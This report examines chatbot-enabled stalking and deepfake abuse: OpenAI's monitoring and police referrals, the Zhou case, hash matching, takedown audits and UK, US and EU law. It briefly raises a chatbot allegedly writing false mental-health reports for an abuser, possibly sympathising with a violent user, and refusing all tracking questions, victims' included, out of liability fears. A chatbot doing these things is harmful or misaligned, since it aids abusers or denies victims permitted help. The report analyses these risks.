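Refusals and consent checks are meant to stop a tool from producing harmful material. When they fail, a company can still notice a dangerous user, close the account or tell the police, and a platform can take down what the user has posted.

### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post of 28 April, explains how the company monitors ChatGPT.

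1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation along with the messages around it and any pattern over time. They dismiss it, find a breach of the rules or pass it up for closer review.
3. For a serious enough breach, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
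4. If a case suggests serious harm in the real world, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

A user can meet the last condition without stating a target, a weapon and a time. But the threshold is still about violence, and much of what stalkers and abusive partners do falls below it. OpenAI's rules forbid harassment and intimidation, so a man who had ChatGPT write dozens of false reports about his ex's mental health, as Doe alleges, could lose his account. OpenAI says most enforcement takes place between the company and the user, so his ex and the police might not be told.

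The post mentions no way for a victim to start this process. Doe says OpenAI never followed up on the report she sent. A victim may know things that no classifier can detect, for example that the user is under a protection order or still has a key to her house. OpenAI would have to check such reports, because an abuser could file a false one to get the victim's account suspended.

The post also doesn't describe warning the person threatened. Psychotherapists have faced this problem for decades. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a psychologist that he was going to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, a woman he was fixated on. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens, which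 can include warning that person. OpenAI often won't know who a user's "ex" is, so the police can usually find her more easily, but her safety then depends on whether they do.

Staff can also review conversations that might warrant a police referral and still not make one. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed conversations about gun violence by Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), some of them wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for referral. They banned the account and told nobody. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had released the shooter's name. In Doe's case, if her allegations are right, the mistake was restoring her former boyfriend's account after a ban.

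OpenAI later suspended that account again, and on 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order could not stop the alleged stalker from using another company's chatbot.

On 30 October OpenAI announced some earlier steps. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse, which could help with a stalker whose questions look harmless one at a time. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out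 that the announcement does not define a warning sign. A man who writes about a woman every night without mentioning violence may not trigger any of these measures.

### Darren Zhou

The Zhou case is the clearest example of a police referral involving a former partner. This report's most detailed source on the case is IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting.

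In March 2026, Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, began telling ChatGPT about his break-up with a woman he had been seeing for six months. He described her hobbies, the places she went and his jealousy of other men, and he said he wanted her back. The messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he also described waiting for her in a gym's car park with a gun. Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

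**Between March and May.** OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI. The press accounts don't give the date.

In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of Zhou's messages to ChatGPT. By then he was threatening the woman's family as well. An officer who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Police went to check that the woman was safe, and they arrested Zhou later that month.

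In June, prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Together the charges carried up to 25 years in prison.

On 13 August, Zhou pleaded guilty to all three charges under a deal that kept him out of prison. He received eight years' probation, and 박 reports that he must wear an electronic monitor for two of those years. The court withheld adjudication, which means it accepted the plea without entering a conviction. Some coverage missed this, including CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), which describes him as convicted in its headline.

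Zhou was also harassing the woman directly throughout this time. She told police that he had been erratic, jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He then kept calling and messaging her, repeatedly questioned her about a man's comment on one of her TikTok videos, and continued to contact her from different numbers. She had taken screenshots of many of his messages.

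Those screenshots would have been good evidence of stalking even without OpenAI's help. But she could not have known that he was describing a plan to kill her and where he would wait. The referral brought police to her door while he was still pursuing her, without her having to report him. This is a benefit because victims often don't report, and the police sometimes do nothing when they do.

No one can know whether the referral saved her life. Zhou may never have meant to carry out the plan, and if he did, the referral might have come too late. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* also dates the threat to March, so his own deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the messages. The delay could have been at OpenAI, the FBI or both.

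The file the sheriff's office received reportedly contained only Zhou's side of the conversation. Without ChatGPT's replies, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it urged him to get help, refused to discuss the plan or sympathised with him. The case therefore cannot help in judging whether chatbots worsen a stalker's fixation, although it is one of the few for which an almost complete record must exist.

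### A father in Brazil

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes another referral, based on a news report that cites the BBC. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

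He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without the replies. The lawyer has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection matches what the Florida officer described, so OpenAI may usually leave out the replies.

There are reasonable grounds for sending police only the user's messages, since they are the evidence of what he intends and sending less material protects his privacy a little. But the chatbot's replies can change what those messages mean. If a chatbot has just asked a user what the villain of his story does next, "I wait outside her house" is fiction. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because replies that encouraged a violent user could be used against it in a lawsuit like Doe's. An independent reviewer, or a rule that the whole conversation goes to the police, would remove the suspicion that OpenAI leaves out replies to protect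 itself.

OpenAI's count would include the farmer as one referral whether or not he is guilty. The referral may have protected a child if he is, but if he is innocent, he lost nearly two months of his freedom because of it.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said in an October post that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and that they are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As evidence, it linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach that appears to be Zhou's.

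Neither referral can have been among the more than 200, because the quarter began on 1 July. Zhou was arrested in May, and the man released on 13 August after 54 days must have been detained in about the third week of June. The two cases are evidence that some referrals lead to arrests, but they do not show how the more than 200 turned out.

Rijo notes that OpenAI also did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest or a charge, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Even a figure for earlier quarters would be hard to interpret. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had worked with outside experts to refine its criteria, so a rise in reports could come from a lower threshold rather than from more dangerous users.

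Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day. Some 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the quarterly total is roughly one referral for every four million weekly users. OpenAI may be reporting only the most extreme cases, but many of those referrals could still be mistaken.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users in a quarter are seriously planning to attack someone. OpenAI's automated systems flag 900 of them. They also wrongly flag one in every 10,000 other users, or about 80,000 people who were writing thrillers, venting or asking about the news. Reviewers dismiss 99.9% of these 80,000, leaving 80, but are cautious and refer only 120 of the 900 dangerous users. OpenAI has made 200 referrals, two in five of which concern harmless people, and 880 of the 1,000 dangerous users go unreported. A process that made 195 correct referrals and five mistakes would have the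 same total.

In November, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, with sections on the classifier's precision, its performance across demographic groups and its known limitations. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly. For police referrals, OpenAI has published a count but not the precision. Precision is harder to measure for threats, because a man who never attacks anyone may have been harmless or may have been stopped. But OpenAI could ask the police what they found and publish how many reports the police judged unfounded.

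OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The most useful figure for this subject would be the number of referrals in which the person threatened was a partner, former partner or relative. The time between the first flag and the call to police would also be useful, given what happened to Zhou's deadline. OpenAI has not committed to publishing either figure.

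### The case against reporting users

The obvious objection is privacy, because to find one man threatening his ex-partner, a company has to scan everyone's conversations, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. OpenAI responds that only flagged material reaches human reviewers, who have limited access and work under confidentiality rules. This is a fair answer for most users, but it may be less reassuring to a victim planning to leave, whose conversations might contain her departure date and new address.

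Referrals can also harm the people they are supposed to protect. A woman who has just been hit may write that she wants to kill her husband. A reviewer who can see the surrounding messages will probably understand, but a police officer who receives only her side of the conversation may not. An abuser who knows his partner's phone passcode could also type threats into her account, which OpenAI might then report to the police. This is an inference, not a documented tactic, but it requires no more access than the cases Jen Reed described to the House of Lords committee, in which someone had secretly saved instructions in a partner's chatbot. Account records might not show that someone else wrote the threats, since the messages would come from the victim's own phone.

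Users might also stop confiding in chatbots if they learn that the company may call the police. Some angry people presumably write to a chatbot instead of writing to their ex. They might keep their thoughts to themselves or move to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody will notice a threat. The Zhou case doesn't support the idea that confiding in a chatbot prevents harassment, because Zhou confided in ChatGPT and still harassed the woman. People also continue to see therapists who have a duty to act on threats, but a therapist explains this at the start and knows the patient, whereas many ChatGPT users have probably never read the policy.

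No published figures show whether users became more guarded after the press covered Zhou's case in August. OpenAI could look for a change in how often people describe violent thoughts, though it would have trouble telling a person who had calmed down from one who had gone elsewhere.

These objections become stronger as the threshold for reporting users to police falls. Reporting a man who says when and where he will kill a woman is easy to defend, even if it is sometimes a mistake. If companies reported everyone who seems controlling, police would receive a great many one-sided accounts of quarrels, and many of the people reported would be victims. For harassment that falls short of a threat to life, suspending the account and taking victims' reports seriously would do less harm than a police referral when the company is wrong.

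### When the police ask first

Police can also ask OpenAI for a user's records. Under its data request policy, OpenAI (2026) discloses data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. "Non-content" requests cover information such as account details, and "content" requests cover material such as conversations. The table combines the company's report for the second half of 2025 with the totals on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

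| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The requests concern every kind of crime, and nothing shows how many involved stalking. Their number is growing quickly, but few investigators seem to be making them. The total of 146 requests for content in six months is very small compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT.

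OpenAI disclosed information in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. Its table doesn't explain why the other nine didn't lead to disclosure. The police may have named someone with no account, or failed to show that anyone was in danger.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals in three months, while governments sent it 28 emergency requests in six months. The company therefore seems to initiate most of the urgent warnings.

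### Beyond OpenAI's own service

A company that monitors less than OpenAI may still be meeting its legal obligations. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, several hundred times its rate of violence referrals. Known abuse images can be recognised by their digital fingerprints and must be reported, while a threat against an adult needs judgement, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cares more about one problem than the other. It does suggest that a company that has to choose is likely to build detection of child sexual abuse material first.

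Referrals from ChatGPT also don't measure abuse carried out with other tools. Florence built his chatbots on two other platforms. An app maker that uses someone else's model may keep the conversations on its own servers and have no safety staff to read them. When someone runs a downloaded model, no company handles the conversations. An abuser who has heard about Zhou can choose one of these options, so a low number of referrals may partly reflect more careful abusers moving to them.

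### Blocking known images

Victims of fake nudes posted online usually want the image removed more than they want its maker identified. The main automatic method is hash matching, which blocks copies of a known image by comparing digital fingerprints, so platforms don't have to exchange the image itself.

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a free service for adults. The victim selects the picture on her phone, and software there calculates its fingerprint, or hash. Only the hash leaves the phone. Participating platforms add it to a list and check users' uploads against the list.

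The hash has to stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, since platforms resize and compress almost everything. PDQ, a method that Meta published in 2019, reduces a picture to 256 ones and zeros that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. A photograph and a slightly smaller copy differ in only a few of the 256 positions, while unrelated pictures differ in about half. A platform treats two images as the same if the number of differences is below a cut-off, but a cut-off set too high will also block unrelated pictures.

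Hashing works fairly well against the older form of image-based sexual abuse. If a former partner has five intimate photographs and the victim has copies of all five, five hashes cover everything he can post on the participating sites. With a generator, he can keep making new images. Each fake has its own pattern and needs its own hash, which the victim can supply only after she has seen the image. Hashing can therefore stop a known image from spreading, but he can continue the abuse with new ones.

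Hashing a fake is still worthwhile because most people who pass on an image didn't make it and won't make another. When a fake has gone round a victim's workplace, colleagues who repost it will be sharing the same image. The woman whose former partner sent his fakes to her first could have hashed them immediately. But if an abuser has only threatened to create an image, the victim has nothing to hash.

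Hash matching also works only where a platform checks. An email to the victim's manager passes through no shared list.

### Reporting an impersonation account

A fake profile is harder to recognise automatically than a known image because its name, face and biography may all be accurate, even though the person they describe does not run the account. Platforms therefore depend on someone reporting it, and they often ask that person to prove their identity.

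A former partner can make it difficult to get a fake profile of a woman removed. If he has a photograph of her passport, perhaps from a holiday booking, he could use it to report her real account as the fake. When the platform removes his profile, he can open another and use a chatbot to write posts and answer messages.

Chatbots that pose as a real person are another thing victims have to search for. Florence's ran for up to ten months. To report them, the woman would first have had to find them on platforms she may never have used. The ten months show how long such a chatbot can stay up without effective intervention, but they don't measure how quickly platforms respond, because the facts Florence admitted don't show whether anyone complained to them.

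### How fast platforms act

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues tested how X handles reports and timed its response. They generated 50 nude images of women who don't exist, posted them on X and reported every one. They reported half through X's form for nudity shared without consent and the other half as infringing their copyright.

| Reported as | Images | Removed | Time |
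|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
| Nudity without consent | 25 | 0 | Still online after more than three weeks |

The images were alike, so the difference must come from how X treated the two kinds of report. X could evidently remove an image within about a day, but it did so for complaints about property and not for complaints about a woman's body. US law gives platforms a strong reason to act quickly on property complaints.

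The test covered one platform, with 25 images in each group. It predates both the Take It Down Act and the Grok scandal, so X may behave differently now. The women were fictional, so nobody could follow up with a lawyer or a second complaint, as a real victim might. But 25 to 0 is far too large a difference to be chance. An audit like this would be cheap to repeat every few months on each large platform, and it would show more about removal than a company's statement that it prohibits such images.

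There is some sign that publicity can get content removed when ordinary reports may not, as with the images on Grok's website that WIRED asked about, but most victims can't get a journalist to ask about their case.

A copyright claim is a poor substitute for a working complaints form, especially against a former partner. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a victim may have a claim if a fake was made from her selfie but not if it was made from a picture her former partner took. A copyright notice must also include the sender's contact details. The platform may pass these on to whoever posted the image, so a woman who has moved to get away from a former partner could end up giving him her new address.

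## Criminal and civil law, and its enforcement

A platform can remove a fake nude, but the person who made it can make another. Legislators and courts have tried four approaches that go further than removal. Prosecutors can charge an abuser with an older offence, such as stalking or coercive control, whatever technology he used. Newer laws criminalise making or sharing a sexualised deepfake. Bans on nudification tools target the people who supply them. Liability rules hold chatbot companies and platforms legally responsible for what their services produce or spread.

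The newer laws differ in which step they forbid.

| Law | Making a fake of an adult | Sharing or publishing it | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Crime since February 2026 | Crime since January 2024 | Crime since June 2026 |
| US, Take It Down Act | Not covered | Crime since May 2025 | Not covered |
| EU, AI Act | Left to national law | Left to national law | Banned since 2 December 2026 |

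These dates show only when each law took effect. Charges and convictions would show that the authorities use the laws. Finding out whether they work would require measuring the abuse in the same way before and after they took effect. For most of these laws, the strongest evidence so far is a conviction or a regulator's announcement.

### Older offences

Florence and Dadig went to prison for stalking offences that do not mention AI. Similarly, under English law, a man who stalks a woman on a chatbot's advice is still the principal offender, as McGlynn and colleagues explain.

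Stalking and coercive control offences suit domestic abuse because they punish a pattern of behaviour. A prosecutor can cover the use of a tracker, two hundred chatbot-written messages and a fake voicemail in one charge, and has to prove who sent the messages but not which program wrote them. A charge for making one fake image would leave out most of what the victim went through.

Victims can also sue the abuser on grounds such as harassment, defamation or misuse of private information. McGlynn and colleagues point out that such cases are expensive and that the abuser may have no money to pay compensation. A woman whose partner has run up debts in her name probably cannot afford to sue.

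The older offences are much weaker against an abuser who makes fake nudes of his former partner but never shows them to anyone or contacts her, because he has probably not stalked or controlled her in the legal sense.

### Making and sharing fakes

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent, whether real or fake, but making a fake one was still legal at that point. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, this distinction followed the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, and was based on the view that the harm came from publication or the fear of it.

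Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consent. The image has to look like a photograph or film, so an obvious cartoon is not covered. The definition of the offence does not mention motive, so it still covers someone who says he was only joking or trying out the software.

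The offence took effect on 6 February 2026 and also covers people who ask for an image, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). This includes men who post a girlfriend's photograph on a forum and ask strangers to make her appear undressed.

Ward's conviction shows that courts are using the new offence. He sent his first AI-generated pictures in May, three months after it took effect. He was identified from the DNA in his parcel, not from the images. Someone who makes such images privately is now committing a crime too, but the police are unlikely to find out unless that person leaves similar evidence.

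The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone online without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological or reputational harm. The maximum sentence is two years if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

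Strahler's conviction shows that prosecutors are using this law too. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June the department also seized domains used to publish fake sexual images. Seizing a domain shuts down that web address, but the operator may have copies of the images and can open another site. Seizures also do little for a woman whose former partner sends a fake image to her relatives.

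Only Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give before-and-after figures, and these can't separate the effect of the House passing the Act from the effect of MrDeepFakes closing. The figures are also a poor test of the Act because it was not yet law.

In Australia, Yeates's prosecution ended without a jail sentence. The eSafety Commissioner has also used the civil courts, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexualised deepfakes of prominent Australian women. That one penalty doesn't show whether other people stopped posting them. In a civil case the regulator needs less proof than a prosecutor and pays the costs, which would help victims who can't afford to sue.

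### Identifying the person who made an image

A law against making fakes is of little use if police can't identify who made them. Wyss and colleagues compared the information available to investigators when the same crime is committed with and without generative AI. They distinguish clues that lead police to a suspect from evidence that tests the case against an existing suspect. Generative AI removes many of the clues but creates new evidence.

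In the main example, a man uploads a sexual video of his partner after she leaves him. If he secretly filmed it, she knows at once who is responsible. If it is a fake, the timing may point to him, but that is weak evidence. The website may hold the uploader's email and IP addresses, but these don't necessarily identify a person.

Other crimes leave fewer clues for similar reasons. A man who nudifies a picture from social media never has to go near the victim, so he avoids the risk of leaving fingerprints or appearing on CCTV that he would run by hiding a camera in a changing room. A blackmailer used to have to chat with someone, often on two platforms, to get an intimate picture. With a fake he can start with the threat, so he has fewer chances to give himself away.

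Police have a better chance of finding evidence once they search a suspect's devices. They may find nudification software, the ordinary photographs he used to make the fake, a copy of the fake, or a saved password for the account that posted it. The company behind the tool may have kept his requests and uploads, but investigators often won't know which company to ask until they have examined his phone.

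Wyss and colleagues conclude that abusers benefit overall. That is probably right for anonymous uploaders, but partner abuse is somewhat easier to investigate. The victim can usually name a suspect, and he may have broken a protection order or called her forty times in a day, which would give police a reason other than the image to search his phone.

Victims can suspect the wrong person, as Shears did when she suspected her ex. A search of his devices would presumably have found no fakes, no software to make them and no sign of the Instagram account. This would not have cleared him completely, because he could have used another phone, but it might have led police to consider other people before August.

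### Bans on nudification tools

Section 99 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a set of data or a service, so the offence can cover apps, websites and downloadable models.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier provided the tool for that use. If a website advertises undressing "a girl you know", its supplier could hardly avoid liability by calling it an art tool in the terms of service. The maximum sentence is three years, and company directors who consented to the offence can be convicted along with the company. A supplier has a defence if it can prove it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent.

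It is less clear how the offence applies to a general-purpose generator. Grok can generate many kinds of images, and xAI would say that it doesn't supply Grok for nudification. A prosecutor might cite the Reuters tests in January, in which rival chatbots refused requests that Grok usually granted, as a sign that reasonable steps were available. The test images predate the ban, so they could not themselves support a charge. A court will probably have to decide a case like this eventually.

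The offence does not cover possessing a nudification tool for adult images, although *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reports that the same Act bans possessing tools for generating child sexual abuse images. A man with a downloaded model therefore breaks the law only when he makes or requests an image, or possibly when he trains an adapter on his partner's photographs. Training an adapter could count as making a thing for use as a generator, but no court seems to have considered the point.

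A web host does not commit the offence by storing a customer's tool if it didn't know about the tool and removes it promptly once it does. A letter from the police telling a host about a tool could therefore be quite effective, because most nudification sites depend on a few large companies. A host that ignored the letter would lose the exemption, although prosecutors would still have to prove the rest of the offence.

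Suppliers abroad are harder to prosecute. The Act explicitly covers what UK nationals and UK companies do overseas. Prosecutors could argue that a foreign company selling to customers in England commits the offence there, but they would still have to bring its owners to court.

The government did not publish police guidance on the offence, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance prepares police to enforce the law, but it is not evidence that any supplier has closed or been charged.

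The EU bans nudification apps through product regulation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, introduced the ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The AI Act regulates companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally, so an abuser who makes a fake at home is still dealt with under each country's criminal law. The ban is too new for anyone to know its effect. A useful first measurement would compare how many nudification sites accept customers in France or Poland in a few months' time with how many did in November 2026.

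US public authorities and companies have sued the makers of these tools. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. The following year, his office reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. That is a more concrete result than most laws in this field have produced, but Indicator's later audit shows that customers still had many nudification services to choose from. In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it from advertising nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram.

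American bans must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was suing to block it. The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Musk or the apps but considers the law so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. If a court agrees, Minnesota's attempt to cover every tool would leave the ban unenforceable.

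### Why a chatbot company is hard to convict

Suppose a chatbot works out a woman's timetable for a stalker, who uses the timetable to follow her. In England and Wales, someone who helps or encourages a crime can be guilty of it as an accessory. McGlynn and colleagues examined whether this could apply to the company behind the chatbot.

Prosecutors would not have to show that the chatbot made any difference, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that the man would have followed her anyway. Proving the company's state of mind would be harder. The Supreme Court held in *Jogee* that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know its essential elements. A court could infer that intention from a chatbot designed for stalkers, but not from the launch of a general-purpose one.

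McGlynn and colleagues describe an argument that a company could become an accessory to stalking its chatbot assisted, if it had already learned that many people were using the chatbot to get personalised stalking advice and had done nothing. The argument draws on two legal principles. Courts have held that someone who creates a danger must take reasonable steps to counteract it, and they can find that a person who foresaw a result as virtually certain intended it.

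Prosecutors would then have to find one person who knew all this and was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". In a large company, the safety team may know about the stalking advice while the executives who could stop it do not. The rule therefore makes small companies easier to convict than large ones. McGlynn and colleagues think a chief executive who has publicly discussed the problem might meet the test.

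Three related offences of encouraging or assisting crime apply even if nobody carries out the stalking. They have the same problem, because someone senior at the company would have to believe that a user was going to commit the stalking offence and that the chatbot would help. Prosecutors can't avoid this by treating the chatbot as the offender and holding its owner responsible, since software can't form a criminal intention.

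To win a negligence claim against the company, a victim would first have to persuade a court that it owes a duty of care to people its users might harm. McGlynn and colleagues note that a knife manufacturer owes no such duty to someone who gets stabbed, but that a court did find a defendant liable for leaving horses unattended in a busy street.

The victim would also have to show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. A company's lawyers would emphasise any earlier harassment, such as the behaviour behind Dadig's first gym bans. Doe might find this easier to prove for the reports on her mental health than for the rest of the harassment.

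Doe's claim that GPT-4o was defectively designed would face another obstacle in England, where strict liability for defective products seems to cover only physical goods. The EU has extended its product liability law to software, and the Law Commission is reviewing the British law.

### A proposed offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new crime that does not require intent. A company or individual would commit it by deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to deal with the danger. A chatbot would be dangerous if it posed a substantial risk of producing certain content, including material that contributes to serious harm to users, unlawful images such as sexualised deepfakes, and help with "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious for platforms. Including priority offences matters for stalking victims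 because they may never have used the chatbot themselves.

They compare this to dangerous driving, which is a crime even if the driver hits nobody. Another model is the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures. Under a similar offence, prosecutors would no longer need to find a guilty executive. The company would have to produce evidence of its safety work, which outsiders currently struggle to see, and prosecutors would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The ban on nudification tools is stricter on this point, because the supplier has to prove the defence.

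Much would depend on how courts interpreted "substantial risk". A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give somebody stalking advice however careful its developer is. If courts added up the risk across all those users, every large chatbot would pose a substantial risk, and each case would depend on whether the company had taken all reasonable steps. A company worried about liability might then make its chatbot refuse every question about tracking, including those from victims. Guidance on reasonable steps could discourage this by also treating needless refusals as a safety failure.

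On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to regulate chatbots through the Online Safety Act, and a minister argued for this in the Commons on 14 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

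Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of making such chatbots available, but Osborne Clarke's more detailed summary of the final Act lists no such offence. Osborne Clarke is probably right, since the government opposed the offence.

### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social networks and search engines in mind, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on features that have little to do with how useful the chatbot is to a stalker. McGlynn and colleagues explain how the rules applied in March 2026.

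| Service | Do the illegal-content duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Grok inside X, where users share what it produces | Yes |
| A site where users build chatbots and share them | Probably |
| ChatGPT, when it shows results from a search engine | Only to those results |
| Grok's standalone app | No |
| Replika | No |

A chatbot that can generate pornography has to check users' ages, even if the illegal-content duties don't apply to it. Age checks protect children from seeing the images, but they don't protect the adults depicted in them.

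This leaves out the services that matter most in partner abuse. Florence's public chatbots would probably fall under the Act if their platforms served British users. But a man may be using a service or feature with no such duties if he asks a standalone chatbot for advice about his ex, or uses an app to make a fake that he sends to her privately.

The gap has also limited Ofcom's response to the Grok scandal. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In February it said the investigation excluded xAI and that the law restricted its ability to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could examine only whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on the network.

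Early in the year, Ofcom said in response to an information request that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI (*Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*). On 14 October it narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The investigation was still open nine months after it began.

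Regulatory pressure may have had an effect much sooner. X announced its broader restrictions on Grok two days after Ofcom opened the investigation, and the images then stopped appearing publicly in large numbers. Journalists and campaigners were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to Ofcom alone. But this is one of the few occasions when a regulator's action came just before a large, measurable fall in abuse.

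The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of AI services to commit priority offences. The power does not itself impose any duty on chatbots, and Osborne Clarke wrote in June that the Act only laid the groundwork. McGlynn and colleagues had objected in March that MPs could accept or reject such regulations but not change them, and that ministers might never make them. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *VAWG-Coded* (2026) welcomed the government's plans for chatbots and for faster removal of images, but asked for them to take effect quickly and for the regulator to enforce them.

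Other countries' chatbot rules mostly protect the person using the chatbot. California requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software, and lets harmed users sue the operator. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies asking how they protect children. The EU's AI Act treats most general-purpose chatbots as a limited risk and requires little more than a reminder similar to California's. These measures would do little for a woman whose former partner uses a chatbot to abuse her.

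The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess how they contribute to gender-based violence, but many chatbots fall outside the Act.

### Removal within 48 hours

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement covers deepfakes and copies of the image, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints advice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. If the image is still online after 48 hours, the victim can report the platform to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

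The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America. The letters show that the FTC is paying attention, but they aren't evidence that the websites removed anything.

The 2024 test of X's reporting forms gives some reason to expect the deadline to work on large platforms. Only the copyright complaints worked in that test, most likely because only they had legal force at the time, and both kinds of complaint now have it.

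Repeating that test under the new law would be difficult. A valid request must come from a real person shown in the image, or someone acting for that person, and must state in good faith that the image was published without consent. Researchers could not honestly say this about images of invented women or volunteers. The FTC is in a better position to check. The complaints it collects from the public will mostly be about failures, but it could also ask platforms how many requests they receive and how long they take to handle each one.

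The 48-hour deadline also gives platforms a reason to remove reported pictures before checking whether the reports are valid. An abuser could exploit this by reporting pictures that the victim posted herself, for example if she earns money on OnlyFans.

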